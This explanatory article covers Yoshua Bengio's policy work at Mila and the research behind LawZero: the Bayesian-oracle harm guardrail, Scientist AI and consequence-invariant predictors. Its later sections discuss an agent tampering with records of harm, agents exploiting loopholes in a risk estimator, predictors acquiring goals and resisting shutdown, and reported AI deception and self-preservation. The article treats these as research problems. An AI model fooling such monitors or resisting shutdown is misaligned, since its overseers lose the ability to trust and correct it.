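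By September 2024, Bengio expected the proposed federal AI law to fail. *Yoshua Bengio says proposed federal AI law stalling is ‘unfortunate’* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that he blamed technology lobbies for turning researchers, investors and founders against any regulation. He predicted that Canada would pass AI laws once the United States did. Lobbying may well have slowed the bill, but his explanation leaves out the opponents who wanted a stronger law and the difficulty of getting both AI rules and a rewrite of privacy law through one committee.

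The parliamentary record confirms that the bill failed. The House of Commons approved it in principle on 24 April 2023, in votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) lists 34 committee meetings after that, the last on 26 September 2024. According to Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform* (2025), the committee was still reviewing the bill clause by clause when Trudeau had the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025. Ending a session kills every unfinished bill, as Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025) explains.

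Therefore, neither Bengio's changes nor the redraft the critics wanted was made. The delay he had warned about did occur. On 1 June 2026, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology was again taking evidence on the risks and regulation of AI (*Evidence, Number 041*, 2026). Bengio had also returned to testify in the new Parliament, and openparliament.ca lists him as appearing as an individual.

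### Teaching officials

Mila's work with public servants was less controversial. Its most intensive course was the AI Policy Compass, which it ran with the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, to explain AI and its implications to decision-makers. By autumn 2024 Mila had given the course six times, in Montréal, Ottawa and Toronto, to a total of 85 people, according to its *Impact Report 2023-2024*. Mila's professors and other experts also spoke about the responsible use of AI in government in a lecture series with the Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal employees. The series reached more than 5,000 people.

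Mila and CIFAR had also just launched AI Insights for Policymakers, which puts officials in touch with AI scientists. It could be more useful than a lecture because officials can bring a problem they are working on. Mila gives no figures for its use.

The figures for the course and the lectures measure attendance, not how much people learned or whether anyone wrote a better policy afterwards. Reaching 85 decision-makers might matter more than reaching 5,000 listeners if the 85 included the people drafting AI rules, but Mila does not say who they were.

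### Human rights and the United Nations

In February 2024, the same month Bengio testified, Mila held its first international conference on AI and human rights. More than 200 people from government, universities, civil society and industry attended over three days. Régis organised it with Benjamin Prud'homme, Mila's vice-president for policy, safety and global affairs, who also worked in the interim report's secretariat. The main theme was the need to build human rights into AI governance, which was also one of Régis's two requests to the parliamentary committee. The opening speakers included Bengio and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for technology.

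Gill's office then organised a September event with Mila and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group linked to the OECD. The event, "Towards a Common Understanding of AI Capabilities, Opportunities and Risks", took place at UN headquarters in New York during the General Assembly. Speakers discussed how to share AI's benefits fairly and manage its dangers. These meetings gave Mila access to senior UN officials, but Mila does not attribute any government or UN decision to either meeting.

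In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Its 40 members come from 37 countries. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on governing AI. According to Mila, one of its central findings was that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. Like the interim report, it contains no policy recommendations. The panel left out military uses of AI and judged the evidence on AI's economic and environmental effects too uneven for firm conclusions. Its next report is due in time for a second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

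Mila presents the panel's report as an example of the institute's commitment to global governance and mentions that several members of its community contributed. However, the panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so Bengio does not represent Mila there. Mila's announcement also does not connect the panel to the human rights conference, the New York event or the interim report. The New York event had much the same aim as the panel, and Bengio led both scientific reviews, but these similarities do not show that Mila's work in 2024 helped create the panel.

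## How did Bengio's research at Mila lead to LawZero?

In February 2024, Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* described how a method might give strong assurance against harm. Three months later, the interim report concluded that no known method did. Bengio was worried about AI systems that are confidently wrong about harm. The usual training methods tend to settle on one explanation of the data, even when many others fit just as well. More data doesn't always help, because records of what happened can fit several accounts of what causes what, and those accounts may imply different outcomes when somebody acts.

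Bengio proposed that an AI should instead consider every plausible explanation, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. If any plausible explanation predicts that an action would cause major harm, such as deaths, the AI should not take that action. The correct explanation must be among the plausible ones, so if it predicts harm, the AI will detect it.

There are infinitely many possible explanations, so no computer can check them one by one. Bengio wanted to train a large neural network to estimate their probabilities and search for those that predict harm. He most feared a "missing mode", a good explanation to which the network gives almost no probability. The network would hardly ever produce it, so nobody would notice the gap. Keeping a bad explanation by mistake would only make the AI too cautious. To reduce the risk of missing modes, he proposed making the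 network explore explanations that it rates as unlikely. He also proposed having it read the scientific literature, so that it could miss only theories that people had also missed, though this would help little against a danger nobody has thought of.

### A bound on the risk of harm

According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Bengio began working on what would become LawZero in the spring of 2024. In June he launched a research team at Mila called Safe AI for Humanity (SAIFH). In August, he and six co-authors turned the idea in the essay into theorems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). They studied a guardrail that checks a proposed action at run time and rejects it if its estimated risk of harm is too high.

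In their paper, a "theory" is a complete account of how the data arise, which assigns a probability to every possible set of observations. The prior is the probability the system assigns to a theory before it sees any data, and the posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards. To get the posterior, the system multiplies each theory's prior by the probability that theory assigned to the observed data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

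Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that person is in the minority. Listening to whoever predicts the most harm is safer, but some members are much less credible than others, so the guardrail needs a rule for whom to ignore.

The mathematics is easier when the data are "i.i.d.", meaning that each observation is drawn independently from the same distribution. The posterior of the true theory then approaches 1 as data accumulate. After enough data, the guardrail can multiply each theory's posterior by the harm it predicts, pick the theory with the highest product, and use that theory's prediction as an upper limit on the true risk. The theorem doesn't specify how much data this requires. An agent's data are also rarely i.i.d., because its actions affect what it sees next.

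Their main result for non-i.i.d. data uses a different rule. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. A low α therefore keeps more of the unlikely theories. Let P(i*) be the prior of the true theory, and δ the chance of failure that the user will accept. If α < δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action under consideration:

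P(harm | data, action, true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | data, action, theory) among the theories kept

The proof uses an earlier result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. Under the condition on α, this posterior therefore stays above α. Since the combined posterior can't exceed 1, the true theory always passes the test for keeping. The highest prediction among the theories kept is therefore at least as high as the true theory's.

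Much depends on α. Suppose, for example, that a guardrail refuses any action with an estimated risk above 0.2, and that there are three theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Posterior as a share of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 100% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 33% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |

The posterior-weighted average prediction is 0.006 + 0.015 + 0.09 = 0.111, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. With α = 0.05, the cautious rule keeps all three theories, uses the highest prediction, 0.9, and blocks the action. With α = 0.2, it drops theory C, uses 0.05, which is lower than the average, and allows the action. If C is true, that action has a 90% chance of causing harm.

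The guarantee is correspondingly weak at the higher setting. If the true theory has a prior of 1/3, δ must be more than three times α, so the guarantee holds with probability just under 85% at α = 0.05 but just under 40% at α = 0.2.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a simulated "bandit", a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and has to learn what reward each gives. Their bandit had ten arms and ran for up to 25 steps. Each arm had a combination of ten features, and a hidden pattern determined which features produced rewards. If the reward at any step went above a set level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended in a "death". The arms with the highest rewards were therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

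Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a low α rejected almost every action, which prevented most deaths but also most of the reward. With a high α, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths. The experiment illustrates the theory, but it gives no reason to think that the cautious rule balances safety and reward better than averaging does.

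The theorem guarantees nothing here unless α is below about 0.001, because there were 1,024 possible patterns, all equally likely at the start. At higher values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem required, but mostly for the safer actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a high α usually underestimated the risk.

Even a guardrail given the true pattern allowed many deaths when its threshold was set at a 10% risk of death per step. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps compounds to a 93% chance of death.

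### What the theorem leaves open

The bound holds only if the true theory has a nonzero prior. To meet this condition, Bengio's February essay proposed representing theories as computer programs, which can express any computable function, and giving shorter programs a higher prior. The set would then include the truth, or at least the best account a person could conceive. But the prior of that theory might be minute, and α has to be even smaller. The guardrail would therefore keep a huge number of theories, some of which would probably predict disaster from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the guardrail overcautious, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent. They also hope to use partial theories, similar to the stories people tell about what could go wrong, which might remove the need for one theory that is right about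 everything.

Exact posteriors are also far too hard to compute for any realistic problem. The plan is to train a neural network to estimate them, so that the slow computation happens in training and answers come quickly at run time. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that these estimates can improve with more computing power even without more data. Safety could therefore increase as AI becomes more powerful, whereas in most catastrophic scenarios it decreases. However, the theorem applies to exact posteriors, and how to correct safely for a network's mistakes is another of the paper's open problems.

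Somebody also has to specify what counts as harm. Bengio would rather have people state the rule in ordinary language than label thousands of examples, because a system could fit the examples too closely and miss the intended rule. The AI would then consider every plausible interpretation of the stated rule. The paper leaves the method for doing this to future work.

It does address one related trick, in which an agent tampers with the record of harm. The theories "this variable shows whether harm occurred" and "this variable shows whether someone recorded harm" make identical predictions while the recording works, so data can't distinguish them. With a low enough α, the guardrail would probably keep both. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can refuse even the first attempt.

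The 2024 paper offers no solution to the last objection, that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. This may be the hardest problem in practice. An agent that tries many plans and keeps those the estimator rates as safe will tend to find dangerous plans whose risk the estimator underestimates.

### From a Mila team to a separate nonprofit

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues published a longer paper on Scientist AI, his proposal for a non-agentic AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals in the world. The guardrail was now one use of a more general system. In March, Bengio announced that he would step down as Mila's scientific director, and Hugo Larochelle succeeded him in September. Bengio still listed Mila as one of his affiliations on a paper in July 2026.

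LawZero (2025) announced its launch on 3 June, with Bengio as president and scientific director and a team of more than 15 researchers. It had raised about US$30 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Early donors included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Mila, where the project had developed, became its "operating partner".

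Bengio presented LawZero as his response to leading AI systems that already showed signs of deception and self-preservation. LawZero said it was a nonprofit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures", which could compromise safety. That is a good reason not to start a company, but it doesn't fully explain why the team left Mila, which was already a nonprofit. But Mila takes government grants and works for industry partners, and most of its research has little to do with Bengio's programme. A separate organisation could raise money and hire for that programme alone. Bengio did not give this as a reason in the launch announcement, but it would fit what LawZero has done since.

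### Can Scientist AI compete with agents?

Companies are building agents because customers want AI that gets things done, and a system that only answers questions might lose to them. Bengio says Scientist AI doesn't have to replace agents. At the launch, the plan was to start from open-source models and use the resulting system alongside an agent to block actions it rated too risky, according to THE Journal's *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Scientist AI could also help scientists by suggesting and assessing hypotheses. For this, LawZero now describes a design in which a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator checks them.

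The reply makes sense, but it changes what Scientist AI has to be good at. A guardrail must predict the consequences of an agent's plans about as well as the agent can, and fast enough that companies don't switch it off. Its developers would also have to do this without rewarding it for real-world results, which is one way other developers improve their agents. And a company that wants to move faster than its rivals can decline to use a guardrail. Bengio had raised this problem when he asked Parliament for binding rules.

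### Can it stay non-agentic?

Critics also doubt that a very capable predictor would remain only a predictor. If training rewards accuracy, the system might learn to make the world easier to predict. It could also come to pursue accuracy as a lasting goal, and might then gather resources and resist shutdown, a concern raised in the interim report.

In July 2026, LawZero published its fullest answer to the problem of unintended goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces these goals to two features of current training. Language models learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives in the process. Developers then reward them for answers that people like, which favours answers that influence people.

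To deal with imitation, they would rewrite most claims in the training data as records of somebody making them, a step they call contextualization. For example, "Red is the best colour" becomes "this person said that red is the best colour". The system must then estimate separately whether a factual claim is true, so users can ask for that estimate instead of what a person would probably write. As of July 2026, they had listed the requirements for contextualization but did not have a finished algorithm.

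The other safeguard is "consequence invariance". The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and what happens after people use its predictions cannot affect that round of training. Developers also may not choose between versions of the predictor based on their real-world outcomes. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training never favours one effect over another. Any agency that users need would come from ordinary program code around the predictor, with criteria that people can inspect.

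Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the predictor's published forecasts affect which way it goes. An agent could use its forecasts to steer the number to, say, +5 from any starting point. If up and down are otherwise symmetrical, a fully consequence-invariant predictor could not do this, because any pull towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image, so consequence invariance does not prevent all steering. The predictor's errors may also break the symmetry, so Bengio and colleagues require only that the training process respect it.

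This leaves the possibility that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. They bound the probability of this as follows:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with similar training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a fraction. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise that share a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million.

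Those numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on the arguments that C and R are small. The argument for R is that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger by a very large amount, or in a coordinated way across many questions, and few predictors would do that by chance. The argument for C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm. Both arguments are plausible, but they don't measure C or R. The paper also acknowledges that consequence invariance is hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

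A predictor might also have knowledge that never appears in its answers, a problem researchers call "eliciting latent knowledge". In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold what it knows but would not lie, and that this is enough for safety. The 2026 paper is more cautious. Its design requires the predictor to write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences and gives each one a probability, but the paper acknowledges that this check could miss knowledge that can't be put into words.

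The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several predictors, or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. The last exclusion matters most for the dispute about competition, since an agent built on Scientist AI is probably the version that could compete. LawZero announced the paper with the conclusion that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", but that applies at best to predictions, and there could still be a trade-off between safety and getting work done.

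### Results and funding up to late 2026

Most of LawZero's published work so far is theoretical. Fornasiere, one of its researchers, lists a 2026 position paper on Scientist AI and the Bayesian oracle paper, which appeared at the UAI conference in 2025. He also lists an experimental paper which found that language models can recognise certain kinds of noise in their internal activity, including dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. Bengio and his co-authors cite the finding as a sign that models might be able to tell when they are being trained.

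LawZero's funding has grown faster than its results. LawZero (2025) announced that a Gates Foundation grant in August 2025 had brought its total funding to over US$35 million. In February 2026, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. In July, LawZero (2026) reported a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA. On 16 September, Canada and Germany announced funding of up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026).

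The full $300 million would be more than five times Mila's income for 2023–24, though LawZero would probably receive it over several years. Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada through the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero will need that computing power to test whether its design works at scale.

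The funding also makes it harder for LawZero to stay independent. It became a nonprofit partly to limit government influence, and two governments may now be its largest funders. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the investment as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", an aim that could conflict with Bengio's wish to treat AI as a global public good.
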